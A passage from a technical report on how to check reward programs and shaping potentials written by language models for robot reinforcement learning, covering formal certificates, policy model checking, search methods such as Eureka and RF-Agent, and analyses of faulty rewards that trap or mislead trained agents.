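| Two-joint arm, neural controller | 4 | Angles and speeds within ±π/8 | Bounds | 3,194 s |
| F/A-18 flight control | 7 | Level set around steady flight | Squares | 52.5 s |
| Epidemic in a ten-node network | 10 | Infection levels from 0 to 1 | Bounds | 77 s |
| Planar arm, 7 links | 14 | Level set around the rest pose | Squares | 75 s |
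| Planar arm, 12 links | 24 | Level set around the rest pose | Squares | 5,812 s |

A coarse grid for the 12-link arm would need 10²⁴ cells, but the sum-of-squares program finished in 97 minutes on a desktop computer. Going from 11 links to 12 multiplied the time by 2.5. At that rate, the program would take about four hours for 26 states, enough to describe the positions and velocities of a seven-joint arm and a free object.

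There are obstacles besides the number of dimensions, and they may matter more. The benchmark replaces the arm's equations with a quadratic approximation under a linear controller, so the proof applies to the approximation. The arm in the benchmark also touches nothing, and contact with an object would abruptly change the equations of motion.

Yarbrough and colleagues use the exact equations of their two-joint arm and a trained neural controller, which helps explain why a system with four state variables took so long. Learning took most of that time, and the final check took 143 seconds. The proof leaves out a box around the goal, within 10⁻⁶ in each coordinate, because rounding errors make the inequality impossible to check there. Since a decreasing V does not keep the arm inside the checked region, the guarantee of reaching the goal covers only starting points in a level set of V that fits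 inside that region.

Two general-purpose verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, failed to finish the same check of the arm within an hour. They had placed first and second in that year's neural-network verification competition. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up bound methods with graphics processors and tests them on six systems, but notes that the computation these methods need still grows rapidly with the number of states.

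Methods that give up proof have reported results for much larger systems. *SCORE* (2026) reports results for a 500-dimensional system within a 10-minute limit. It searches at random for the worst violations and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate whether a worse one remains. That may be good evidence, but it is not a certificate in the sense of this report, because the search can miss a violation.

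### Searching for counterexamples

Random sampling is the simplest search, but in many dimensions it misses large faults. If a program is faulty in a region that spans a third of the range of each of the 13 position dimensions, that region makes up about one part in 1.6 million of the space. A million random samples then have a better than even chance of missing it.

A tester can find traps better with a directed search, which starts from many random states, repeatedly takes the move that raises Φ most, and records where each run stops. Any stop away from the goal violates the progress condition. In the pocket world with the straight-line potential, every run that starts deep inside the pocket ends at its bottom. The chance of finding a trap this way depends on how many starting points lead to it, not on the trap's size. The traps that the search misses are therefore mostly those that few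 starting points lead to, but a learner that spends its time in an unusual part of the space may still reach them.

Counterexamples become harder to find as a candidate improves. For the two-joint arm, Yarbrough and colleagues compared a network from early in training with a later one that was almost correct. The early network had violations in 545 linear pieces, and all three tools found one within 3 seconds. The late network had violations in only one piece. Hyperlyve found a counterexample in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 3,160 seconds, while Vibecheck timed out after an hour. A short search that finds nothing is therefore weakest as evidence of correctness when the program has already been repaired several times.

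### Functions that a machine writes and a machine checks

Machine-written rewards need a model to write the function and a separate program to check it, and the closest working example of this is with Lyapunov functions. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to read a system's equations and write a formula for a Lyapunov function V. They made training examples by choosing V at random and then constructing equations under which it decreases. Sum-of-squares programs or numerical and SMT checks then tested the model's formulas.

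The paper's best model found a valid Lyapunov function for 10.1% of random polynomial systems with two to five equations, compared with 2.1% for the best existing tool tested. Many of the remaining systems may have no Lyapunov function, since most random systems are unstable. On non-polynomial systems with two or three equations, the model's success rate was 12.7%.

Alfarano and colleagues also measured how often the checkers fail on functions that are correct by construction. With a 10-minute limit, the SMT solver timed out on 17.4% of them and the sum-of-squares program on 10.4%. With a one-hour limit, the rates fell to 5.9% and 4.7%. Neither checker judged a correct function incorrect, but because both timed out on some correct functions, a timeout is only weak evidence against a candidate.

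In *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), a small language model proposes only the terms of the formula, such as x₁² or x₁eˣ¹, and a convex program computes their coefficients. When none of 50 proposals works, a local search adds, removes or swaps terms. On 109 systems from the control literature, SLyM found an accepted function for 92, compared with 68 for the sum-of-squares package SOSTOOLS and 41 for the earlier transformer. Some of the 92 passed numerical tests rather than a formal proof, so they are not all certificates. The same division of labour would suit navigation functions, with fixed code choosing k.

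Cao and colleagues accept a function only if its required conditions are proved. Their language model proposes the function and, where the system needs one, a controller. SMT solvers get 30 seconds for each condition, and any they cannot settle go to a second agent, which writes a proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. This agent cannot change the statement, so it cannot succeed by proving something easier. The system certified 81 of 105 problems, including 22 that SMT solvers alone could not have settled. Single proposals without feedback succeeded on about 60%.

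One example is a safety problem in the plane. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle. SMT solvers proved that the controller respects its limits, that the starting region lies inside the circle and that the forbidden disc lies outside it. The last condition is that the function always increases over time on the circle, so the system turns back inwards. This condition involves a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. Lean accepted the agent's third attempt at a proof, which showed that the function increases at a rate of at least 0.3.

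The same procedure could produce a shaping potential. A model would write V, a checker would certify it, and fixed code would use −V, adjusted at the end states, for potential-based shaping. But all these systems have explicit equations, while a reward program usually comes with a physics simulator instead. Someone would first have to write equations that describe the simulator closely enough for the proof to be useful.

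### Checking the policy instead of the reward

A tester who cares only whether the robot does its task can verify the trained policy instead of the reward. This check covers changed optima and training stalls as well as traps, because each matters to the tester only through the behaviour it produces. Verifying the policy is also often a smaller problem, because a fixed policy has a single action in each state and the computer needs to check only the states that the policy can reach.

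Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses no reward. A language model receives a formal description of an environment and a requirement, such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.8", and writes the weights of a small neural network directly as numbers. For example, two neurons are enough to compute whether a fuel gauge shows at least 4 units. The language model can then repair the weights using a list of optimal actions. The program Storm computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement, using the whole set of reachable states rather than estimating from trial runs, so the result is exact up to a small numerical error. If the probability is too low, the language model receives the result and tries again.

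Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with three runs each in three environments:

- In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. The model has 17 states, and the best possible chance of success is 82.2%.
- In Transporter, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid completes two jobs and has to refuel at least twice. This takes 8,560 states.
- In Stock Market, a trader tries to turn a capital of 5 into 50, which takes 14,551 states.

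All 18 policies reached the best possible probability on the first attempt, before any repair. The result is strong, but the environments are small, and the language models may have seen them during training.

For a tester, the more useful finding is that ordinary accuracy predicts success badly. Two taxi policies chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states and still completed both jobs with certainty, because they never reached the states where their choices were wrong. A stricter requirement was that the taxi must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel, and one policy met it with certainty at first. Repairs then raised that policy's accuracy from 37.9% to 98.4% but lowered its probability of meeting the requirement to 0, so a test on randomly chosen states would have favoured the broken policy. One round of feedback from Storm restored the probability.

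Yarbrough and colleagues provide a continuous counterpart to Gross's work, with a proof that covers a two-joint arm together with its trained controller. Both approaches need a model of the environment, and Gross's also needs that model to have few enough states to enumerate, so neither avoids the number of grid points required for a seven-joint arm with an object.

A proof about a policy also holds only for that policy and task. Gross took the six taxi policies that completed two jobs with certainty and checked them on a version with three jobs and 16,496 states. Four completed the third job with certainty. The other two never did, because they failed in states after the second job, which the original requirement did not cover. Every retrained policy needs a new check, whereas a certified potential can guide any number of training runs in the same environment.

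## Training experiments with reward programs written by language models

Most developers who use machine-written rewards do not try to prove anything about them. They train a simulated robot with each candidate program, measure how often it succeeds and keep the program that did best. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, turned this into an automatic search:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the simulator code that defines the robot's state and actions, and writes 16 reward programs.
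2. PPO trains a policy with each program that runs.
3. A separate success measure, written by people, scores each policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, its score and a record of how each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

The search runs for five rounds and starts afresh five times, so a single task can take 400 training runs.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Twenty of the tasks need a pair of five-fingered hands, for example to pass an object across or turn a cup, and success on these is scored as 1 or 0. On 24 of the 29 tasks, the machine-written rewards did at least as well as rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. The benchmarks' designers had tuned the training settings for the human-written rewards, which favored those rewards, but Eureka had hundreds of attempts at each task.

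*Text2Reward* uses a user's comments on videos in place of Eureka's success measure. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards for 17 manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, the resulting policies matched or beat those trained with expert-written rewards in both success rate and learning speed.

### Later searches

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges candidate reward programs in a tree. Each node holds one program and its training result, and the search divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried. The language model can change a program's terms or weights, borrow from a high-scoring program elsewhere in the tree, or write a deliberately different program.

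Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and REvolve on 17 tasks, giving every method 80 candidates for seven of the tasks and 512 for the other ten. They scored the seven tasks on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the success measure alone and 1 is the result of training on the expert-written reward. When GPT-4o wrote the rewards, RF-Agent averaged 2.68, REvolve 2.03 and Eureka 2.00.

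The cabinet-opening task accounts for much of these averages. The expert reward scores 0.11 on it and the success measure alone scores 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 counts as almost 11 on the scale. Without that task, the averages are 1.34 for RF-Agent, 1.19 for Eureka and 1.11 for REvolve, so the machine-written rewards are still ahead of the experts', but by much less.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, studied when comparisons between candidate reward programs can be trusted. They copied a partly trained policy, briefly continued training each copy with a different reward, and measured which copy did best at the task. The rankings were unstable while the policy was weak and became informative only after it reached a level of skill that differed between tasks. A short trial from scratch can therefore reject a good program, because if a robot never reaches a handle, the trial cannot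 show which reward is better for pulling it.

### Why training may be check enough

The case for relying on training is strong. Users want a robot that does its task, and testing the trained policy measures directly whether it does. Like a formal check of the policy, this test covers all three kinds of spurious optimum. It uses the full simulator, including contact, so nobody has to write out equations of motion. It also works on two-handed tasks, which involve systems far more complex than the arms that verifiers have certified.

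Training can also answer questions that the code alone cannot. In the cabinet-door program discussed earlier, hovering at the handle could be the best policy at γ = 0.95, depending on how much movement the simulator counts as stillness. Xie and colleagues show a robot opening the door after training with a program that GPT-4 wrote for this task without examples. The user gets the intended behavior whether the stillness check tolerates slow movement or the learner never found the hovering policy that would have earned more reward.

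Some features of code that rule out a proof also seem to help training. Xie and colleagues removed the if-statements from the expert-written rewards for six tasks, leaving only sums of terms. On three simple tasks, such as lifting a cube, these sums did about as well as the programs GPT-4 wrote without examples, but they failed on the three harder tasks. The if-statements that create jumps in a reward also guide the robot from one stage of a task to the next.

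Requiring a familiar form could exclude good rewards too. Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with human-written ones, and that a few that correlated negatively still led to much better performance.

The same tolerance lets mistakes survive. Ma and colleagues print a reward program for turning an object in a robot hand, in which a revision added a penalty on spinning. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to 0.2 just above that, and then shrinks as the object spins faster, to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. A term meant to discourage fast spinning therefore penalizes speeds just above 0.5 the most. If the success measure ignores speed, a search based on it won't favor programs that correct the error.

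### Thirteen environments

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments on how machine-written rewards fail. They used nine grid worlds, in which an agent finds keys, opens doors and crosses rooms, and four simulated robots: two arms that reach for a target (Reacher and FetchReach) and two machines that run or hop (HalfCheetah and Hopper). PPO trained every policy, with γ = 0.99, under five conditions:

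- no shaping, so the agent had only the environment's own reward;
- a single program from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5;
- a program that the model revised up to three times after short trial runs, using automated warnings about what had gone wrong;
- a hand-written shaping reward;
- a novelty bonus, which rewards unfamiliar states whatever the task is.

The table gives success rates in per cent over the last 100 training episodes, except in the last two rows, which give average return. Each figure is the mean of ten runs with different random seeds, or six for the revised programs in the last two rows.

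| Environment | No shaping | Single program | Revised program | Hand-written | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 64.3 | 88.8 | 63.6 | 85.5 |
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 13.2 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
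| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 6.1 |
| MultiRoom | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 67.5 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 | 1,580 |
| Hopper (return) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 | 549 |

An agent's success can depend heavily on which reward program it is trained with. On the larger DoorKey grid, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the success rate averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across runs. Each run used a different program, so Wang and colleagues also trained five programs with each of five random seeds to separate the effect of the program from that of the seed. The choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on this grid, with an uncertainty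 range of 66% to 100%. In KeyCorridor the estimate was 50%, but the range of 0% to 90% is too wide to tell how much the program mattered.

Revision helped most in DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, and extra training does not explain the gain. Single programs trained for as many episodes as the revised programs had used in total reached only 57.9% and 54.8%. It is less clear that the automated warnings were responsible. In DoorKey 8×8, revision with warnings gave 97.6%, revision with only the success rate and mean reward as feedback gave 68.6%, and adding a fixed list of common mistakes to the prompt gave 87.6%. Writing three independent programs and keeping the one that did best in a short trial gave 92.3%, and ten runs are too few to distinguish this from the result for revision with warnings.

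### The bonus for walking

Wang and colleagues then took 49 programs from revision logs and labelled the main fault in each. They labelled 23 as reward flooding, in which rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing, and 17 as misuse of the environment's semantics or interface. The other nine were rare or mixed cases. Because all 49 programs already needed repair, the counts don't measure how often language models write bad rewards. The labels also depend partly on judgement. A second language model agreed with 35 of the 49 and put eight of the 23 flooding cases in other categories.

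The clearest case of flooding is a program for DoorKey 8×8 that gave a reward of 0.02 for each forward step. The agent walked in circles, like the bicycle that circled its starting point, and succeeded in about 5% of episodes.

At γ = 0.99, walking forward forever has a discounted return of 0.02/0.01 = 2. Reaching the goal gives about 1 and ends the episode, so even an agent next to the goal does better by continuing to walk. Turns give no reward, but a loop with three forward steps for every turn still returns about 1.5, more than reaching the goal. The optimal policy is now to keep walking, so more training would not teach the agent to reach the goal.

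With a time limit, the best plan is to keep walking and step into the goal just before time runs out, which collects both rewards. But the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and no clock, so it cannot time that step.

A bonus of c per step, collected forever, is worth more than a success reward of 1 whenever c is greater than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.01, and Wang and colleagues print a program with a per-step bonus of exactly that size. It gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step on which the agent holds the key while the door is closed. They call the last term "reward flooding".

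Holding the key forever is worth 0.01/0.01 = 1. Opening the door is worth 0.25 at once, plus a success reward of about 1 that shrinks by 1% with each step to the goal. Opening the door is better if the goal is at most 28 steps beyond it, which is always true on an 8-by-8 grid, so this program keeps the intended optimum. Its success rate of 29% after 500 trial episodes suggests the learner was slow or had stalled, although the bonus for holding the key may well have slowed it. The label "reward flooding" therefore covers different faults, since the other program needs a new reward and this one might have succeeded with more training.

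The final version of that program reached 99% after full training. Wang and colleagues credit part of the improvement to new code that tracks the agent's progress across the room. In the printed program, that code records the farthest column the agent has reached but never adds anything to the reward. The remaining terms are a one-time bonus for the key, another for the door and a small penalty for staying in one cell for more than 60 steps. The bonuses give the agent no reason to take a detour, because every successful route in this grid needs both the key and the door. In the earlier example, where one route needed no key, a one-time bonus for the key did change the optimum.

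In some cases of interface misuse, the program used the wrong number for an action, so a bonus meant for one action went to another. If the agent can collect such a bonus repeatedly, the optimum may change. In other cases, the program looked up information that the environment did not provide. A bonus that depends on this information may never be given, which leaves the agent with only the task reward. The optimum is then correct, but the agent may stall because it rarely succeeds. Bonuses that are too small have the same effect, but Wang and colleagues found only one clear case of those.

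### A stacked cube that stays in the gripper

Xie and colleagues describe a similar failure in manipulation. A robot arm had to place one cube on another and let go. After training with the reward program GPT-4 wrote, the arm put the cube in the right place but never released it.

The program gives 5 points per step once the cube rests on the other cube and the gripper has let go. Before that, it gives up to 1 point for how close the gripper is to the cube, 1 for holding the cube, and up to 1 for how close the held cube is to its target. An arm that keeps holding the cube at its target therefore earns about 3 points per step.

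Whether the reward has changed the optimum here depends on whether success ends the episode. If the episode continues to its time limit, letting go raises the reward from 3 to 5 points per step, so releasing the cube is the best policy and the learner has stalled. It probably stalls because the arm loses the points for holding and placing as the gripper opens, and gets the 5 points only if the cube comes to rest in the right position. If success ends the episode, holding on is optimal, because it earns a discounted total of 3/0.05 = 60 points at γ = 0.95, while letting go earns 5 points once.

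The repair suggests that it was a stall. After a user remarked that the robot should release the cube, GPT-4 raised the reward to 10 points per step for a released cube and about 5 for one held in place. If success had ended the episode, this change would have made holding even more attractive, since holding would have been worth 100 and releasing 10. Instead, the robot began to complete the task in some attempts. A further request for a denser reward brought the success rate close to 100% when the first program had been written with an example to follow, but helped less when it had been written without one.

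### Is FourRooms a potential-field trap?

All of these failures could occur without a trap in the potential. A trap is most likely in FourRooms, where an agent has to reach a goal through gaps in the walls between four rooms. A reward for straight-line nearness to the goal would create traps behind those walls, much like the one at the U-shaped wall. Without shaping, the agent reached the goal in 27.2% of episodes on average, and every kind of shaping lowered that rate.

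With ten runs, chance could explain the small difference for the revised programs, at 23.3%, but would not easily explain the larger differences for the single programs and the hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues suggest the bonuses interfere with exploration, but they did not measure where the agents got stuck.

Two details suggest that a trap is not the whole explanation. First, the novelty bonus has no potential that points towards the goal, yet it did worst, at 6.1%. It was also badly tuned in at least one other world, DoorKey 5×5, which the agent solved every time with the bonus at a tenth of the strength. Shaping can evidently do harm here without a potential-field trap. Second, the structured information available to the reward programs includes the agent's position but not the goal's. A program can therefore calculate nearness to the goal only when the goal is in the agent's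 field of view or the language model has guessed where it is. A wrong guess could create a trap.

The question could be settled with little computing, since each layout has only about a thousand combinations of position and direction. A tester would fit a potential to each program's shaping term, as described earlier, and list the states from which no action raises it. The tester would then record where agents spend their time in failed episodes. If agents with shaping gather at the listed states and agents without it do not, a trap is a good explanation. Replacing the potential with one based on the shortest open path should then restore the success rate.

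The tester should also calculate the best policy under each reward program, which is feasible on a grid this size if the program's memory is simple. If that policy avoids the goal, the optimum has changed. If it reaches the goal and the potential has no traps, the bonuses must be slowing the learner in some other way.

### Who checks the success measure?

A search that selects rewards by training outcome depends on its success measure. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that different people often write the task description and the success code, and that the two may disagree. For example, a user may ask for a humanoid robot to stand up, while the code only tests whether its torso is above a certain height. A robot could pass this test by jumping. Heng and colleagues have a separate language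 model reconcile the description with the code before the search begins.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. They used a person's written comments, instead of a success measure, to train a humanoid to run, and asked 20 people to compare it with one trained on the best reward Eureka had found using a measure of speed. A large majority preferred the version trained with human comments, which ran somewhat more slowly but had a steadier gait.

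Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) regard the need for a human-made success measure as Eureka's main limitation, and in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* they have language models write the measure too. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better. They also find that the average candidate fails, so the search has to run several times, which makes the choice of measure more important. If the same model writes both the reward and the test, it can make the same mistake in both. For example, a reward for hovering at a drawer handle would pass a test that counts nearness to the handle as success. The success measure is the one piece of code that a person should still write or inspect to catch changed optima.

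### One learner, a few seeds and the best moment

A training result applies to the combination of reward program, learning algorithm and settings that produced it. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently when only the settings change. A calculation of the reward's optimum does not depend on the learning algorithm, so it would still hold if someone retrained the robot with a better one. A better algorithm may do worse at the task under a faulty reward, because it is more likely to find a loophole that PPO missed.

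A small number of runs can also miss occasional failures. If a program fails in one out of ten training runs, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all succeed. Ma and colleagues use five runs for their final evaluations, as do Gao and colleagues.

Both also score each run by its best checkpoint, which can hide a later collapse. Wu and colleagues measured such a collapse on the cabinet-opening task that dominates RF-Agent's average. With eight seeds and a reward designed to follow the task closely, the success rate peaked at 0.215 on average but ended at 0.022. Starting with an easier reward and then switching raised the peak to 0.389 and the final rate to 0.163. People designed these rewards, so the collapse is not limited to machine-written programs, and unstable training may be the cause. But a changed optimum can produce the same curve, because the robot learns the task on the way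 to behavior that earns more reward. In either case, a developer who keeps the best checkpoint gets a working policy, but one who keeps the reward program and trains a new robot for longer may not.

### Alarms that misfire

Automated warnings are meant to catch faulty rewards before full training. Wang and colleagues' detector reports reward hacking when the mean reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. It catches the agent that is rewarded for walking, whose reward passes 0.5 after 26 forward steps. But their prompt recommends one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for subgoals. An agent that has learned two-thirds of the task, picking up a key and opening a door for 0.3 each, would have a reward of 0.6 and no successes, so the detector would wrongly report hacking.

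False alarms from the hacking detector may have hurt performance in KeyCorridor. When Wang and colleagues removed the detector, the success rate rose from 71% to 100%. That comparison used only three seeds, too few to be reliable. In the same experiment, removing a different detector, for learning that has stopped improving, lowered the rate from 71% to 18%, but that detector needs more than 1,000 trial episodes to act and the trials had only 500, so its removal could not have caused the drop. In a separate test with up to five seeds, making the hacking detector less sensitive lowered the KeyCorridor average from 53% to 48%, and making it more sensitive raised it to 74%.

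The evidence from HalfCheetah and Hopper is better because the cause is known. These tasks don't define success, so the success rate was always zero, even when the mean reward was around 2,000. The detector flagged hacking after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. Wang and colleagues changed the detector's test to follow the trend in returns, which stopped the false alarms but did not make revision reliably better than a single program. Hopper mainly needed more training. With 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 and no shaping, its return rose from 453 to 882, well above the result of any reward program they tried.

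## Training experiments in which a model supplies only the potential

Several research groups now use a model only to estimate how close each state is to completing the task, rather than to write a whole reward program. These estimates become the potential Φ, and a few lines of fixed code compute γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) and add the result to the task reward. Because the model does not write the reward formula, it cannot add a bonus for every forward step or for standing still beside a closed door.

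This design is justified by the shaping theorem, which holds however bad the potential is. Wrong scores can slow learning, but they cannot change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, conclude that a small, cheap model can do the scoring, since its mistakes only lengthen training. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* recommends that every system that shapes rewards with a language model use the potential-based form or justify not using it. Text2Reward and Eureka do not use this form, so the theorem does not cover them.

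### Ranking pairs of images

In Müller and Kudenko's system, a vision-language model is given two camera images and a short goal, such as "Open a drawer", and picks the image closer to the goal. It labels 20 pairs after every 4,000 training steps. A small network learns a score that agrees with the labels, and fixed code scales the score to a potential between 0 and 0.9, just below the reward of 1 for success. End states get a potential of 0. Whenever the network changes, the code recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored steps with the new potential in both terms, so the rewards remain potential-based.

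Müller and Kudenko trained simulated robot arms on four tabletop tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and three tasks in a cluttered kitchen, with five runs per task. They compared their method with the task reward alone, a hand-written dense reward and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns the same kind of score but gives it directly as reward at every step. To measure the accuracy of the labels, they had the model compare 100 images from expert runs of each task. Always choosing the second image would be right 49.5% of the time.

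| Task | Correct labels | Result with the learned potential |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Better than the task reward alone, similar to RL-VLM-F |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Better than both |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Better than both |
| Button press | 59.4% | Better than both, and than the hand-written reward |
| Window open | 54.7% | Better than the task reward alone, similar to RL-VLM-F |
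| Door open | 48.5% | Slightly better than the task reward alone, worse than the hand-written reward |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | Slightly better than the task reward alone, worse than the hand-written reward |

The comparison with RL-VLM-F is the best evidence for the design, because both methods learn from the same kind of labels and differ mainly in how they use the score. On three tasks, using the score itself as the reward led to poor policies, while using the differences between successive scores did not. A changed optimum would explain the poor policies, but nobody calculated the optimum.

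The evidence that the potentials sped up learning is weaker. In a separate test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a labeller whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 times at each setting. Labels that were right at least 60% of the time helped. When every label was wrong, the robot learned more slowly at first than one trained on the task reward alone, but later overtook it. A potential can therefore beat the task reward alone without being a good one. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made exploration more efficient even when the labels were wrong. The learner also stored up to 1,000,000 past steps when it had only the task reward, but 200,000 when it had the learned potential. A run with a constant potential and the smaller store would show how much of the gain came from the labels.

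### Random errors and consistent errors

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) studies what happens when a language model ranks the same pair of states inconsistently. If its answers split evenly, training gives both states the same score, so a move between them earns nothing. An inconsistent ranking therefore produces an uninformative reward instead of a misleading one. In a potential, this replaces a false slope with a flat region. The progress condition still fails there, but a flat region does not pull the robot back when it wanders off.

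Asking a model to rank the same pair several times helps when its errors are independent. Lin simulated rankings with 60% accuracy in a grid world with two locked doors. With one answer per pair, the agent's average return was near zero, and with ten it was almost optimal. If each answer is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of ten is wrong for 17% of pairs and tied for another 20%. Llama-3 8B and Mixtral, asked once per pair, ranked 54% to 65% of pairs correctly in the two worlds with locked doors, and agents failed to learn there. Asking Mixtral five times improved learning in all four environments where Lin tried it, including the world with one locked door.

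Repeating a query cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time, and Müller and Kudenko's data suggest that this matters. Their model saw each pair of images in both orders, and on the Meta-World tasks it chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons. When it chose the second image in both orders, the two labels cancelled out, so the useful information came from pairs where it sometimes chose the first. The published counts imply that for the window task its choices of the first image were right about 90% of the time, which explains how labels with an overall accuracy of 54.7% could still help. For the drawer task, those choices were wrong about two-thirds of the time. The drawer labels were therefore worse than random labels, and asking again would probably have repeated the mistake.

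The shaping theorem does not cover Lin's reward, which replaces the task reward and leaves out γ. In a task that never ends, the discounted sum of plain score differences equals (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the scores themselves, minus the score at the start. Rewards based on differences and rewards based on scores then have the same optimal policies, so any advantage of Lin's method in such a task must come from easier learning. In a task that ends at the goal, the two can have different optima, because using scores as rewards can give an agent a reason to wait near the goal.

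### A trap in a published potential

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes the potential as code. It divides a task into subtasks, such as "grasp object", and writes a function that identifies the robot's current subtask from the state. A second function measures progress within that subtask from 0 to 1 and adds the number of subtasks already completed. Fixed code turns the total into a shaping term and adds a bonus for success.

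Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks and five from ManiSkill, another robot simulator, with five runs each. It outperformed Text2Reward, ELLM (in which a language model only plans the subtasks) and the simulators' expert-written rewards on nearly every task. On two tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the others succeeded less than 15% of the time. The robot's policy also received a description of the current subtask. Without that description, it learned more slowly but still outperformed Text2Reward, so the potential accounts for at least part of the method's gain over Text2Reward.

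They also tried giving the progress score itself as a reward at every step. The success rate rose and then fell while the total reward kept growing, as happens when the optimum has changed. When they used the score as a shaping potential instead, the success rate did not collapse.

The potential can still contain traps, and the one example that Zhang and colleagues print has a clear one. It is for picking up an object and carrying it to a goal, and it works out as follows:

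- While the gripper is more than 30 centimetres from the untouched object, Φ is 0. The code divides the current distance by itself instead of by the starting distance.
- Within 30 centimetres, Φ is 1 plus twice the hand's height above the object in metres, whether or not the hand is holding anything.
- Once the object has left the table, Φ is 3 minus the distance to the goal divided by the distance the object has moved.
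- At the goal, Φ is 1.

When the gripper is empty, Φ is highest, at about 1.69, with the hand 30 centimetres directly above the object. (The code measures the hand's height 4.5 centimetres above the gripper's tip.) Moving up or sideways takes the gripper out of range, and Φ drops to 0. Moving down towards the object also lowers Φ, to 1.09 at the object. Since every movement lowers Φ, this position is a trap in the potential, similar to the one where the gripper hovers beside a drawer handle.

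Escaping this trap means moving the object through a long stretch of lower potential. If the goal is 20 centimetres away, moving the object the first centimetre towards it lowers Φ to −16, and Φ does not return to 1.69 until the object has gone more than 40% of the way. Φ falls without limit as the distance moved approaches zero, although the theorem requires a bounded potential. When the object reaches the goal, Φ drops from about 2.5 to 1.

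Zhang and colleagues print the program as an example of what the model can write and do not mention these faults. One program is not enough to tell how common such traps are, but it shows that a language model can introduce a trap while following a prompt that asks for progress from 0 to 1 in every subtask.

### Potentials computed from camera images

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, compute the potential with a small network that reads two camera images and a sentence describing the goal. They trained the network on 24 simulated tasks that already had expert-written rewards, teaching it which of two states had the higher reward. They then used PPO to train policies on eight of those tasks, with a reward for success plus the shaping term.

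PPO solved a few of the tasks, such as closing a window, with the success reward alone. It solved most of the others only with the learned potential or the expert reward, and it never solved the assembly task. The network had learned from expert rewards for all eight tasks, so this experiment shows that a network can copy a good reward from images, but not that a model can supply one for a new task.

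Krack and colleagues also applied the network to closing a drawer, after training it only on opening one. Along an expert's path, the predicted score starts high, falls as the hand moves away from the drawer, and peaks when the drawer closes. They present this as an advantage over models trained on expert videos, which would learn to reward the retreat. The starting position is a trap only if the retreat is necessary. If the hand has to back away to get in front of the drawer, it faces the same problem as the robot in the U-shaped wall, and the potential discourages the only way out. If there is a direct route, the expert took a detour and the score should fall. The scores along one path don't show whether a direct route exists, so a tester would have to try other moves from the start.

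Average accuracy does not reveal traps either. The network ranked pairs correctly more than 80% of the time when their rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. But whether a state is a trap depends on how its reward compares with those of its immediate neighbours. These rewards are often almost equal, and the test left out pairs that differed by less than 1%.

Krack and colleagues warn that the shaping theorem does not apply to their potential, because images show only part of the state. This seems too strong, because a state that always produces the same images always gets the same score, so the shaping terms cancel as usual. States that look alike share a potential, which can make the potential less helpful but does not change the optimum. A shaking camera could give the same moment two different scores, but computing the score once and using it in both terms would prevent that.

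### Milestones for text-based agents

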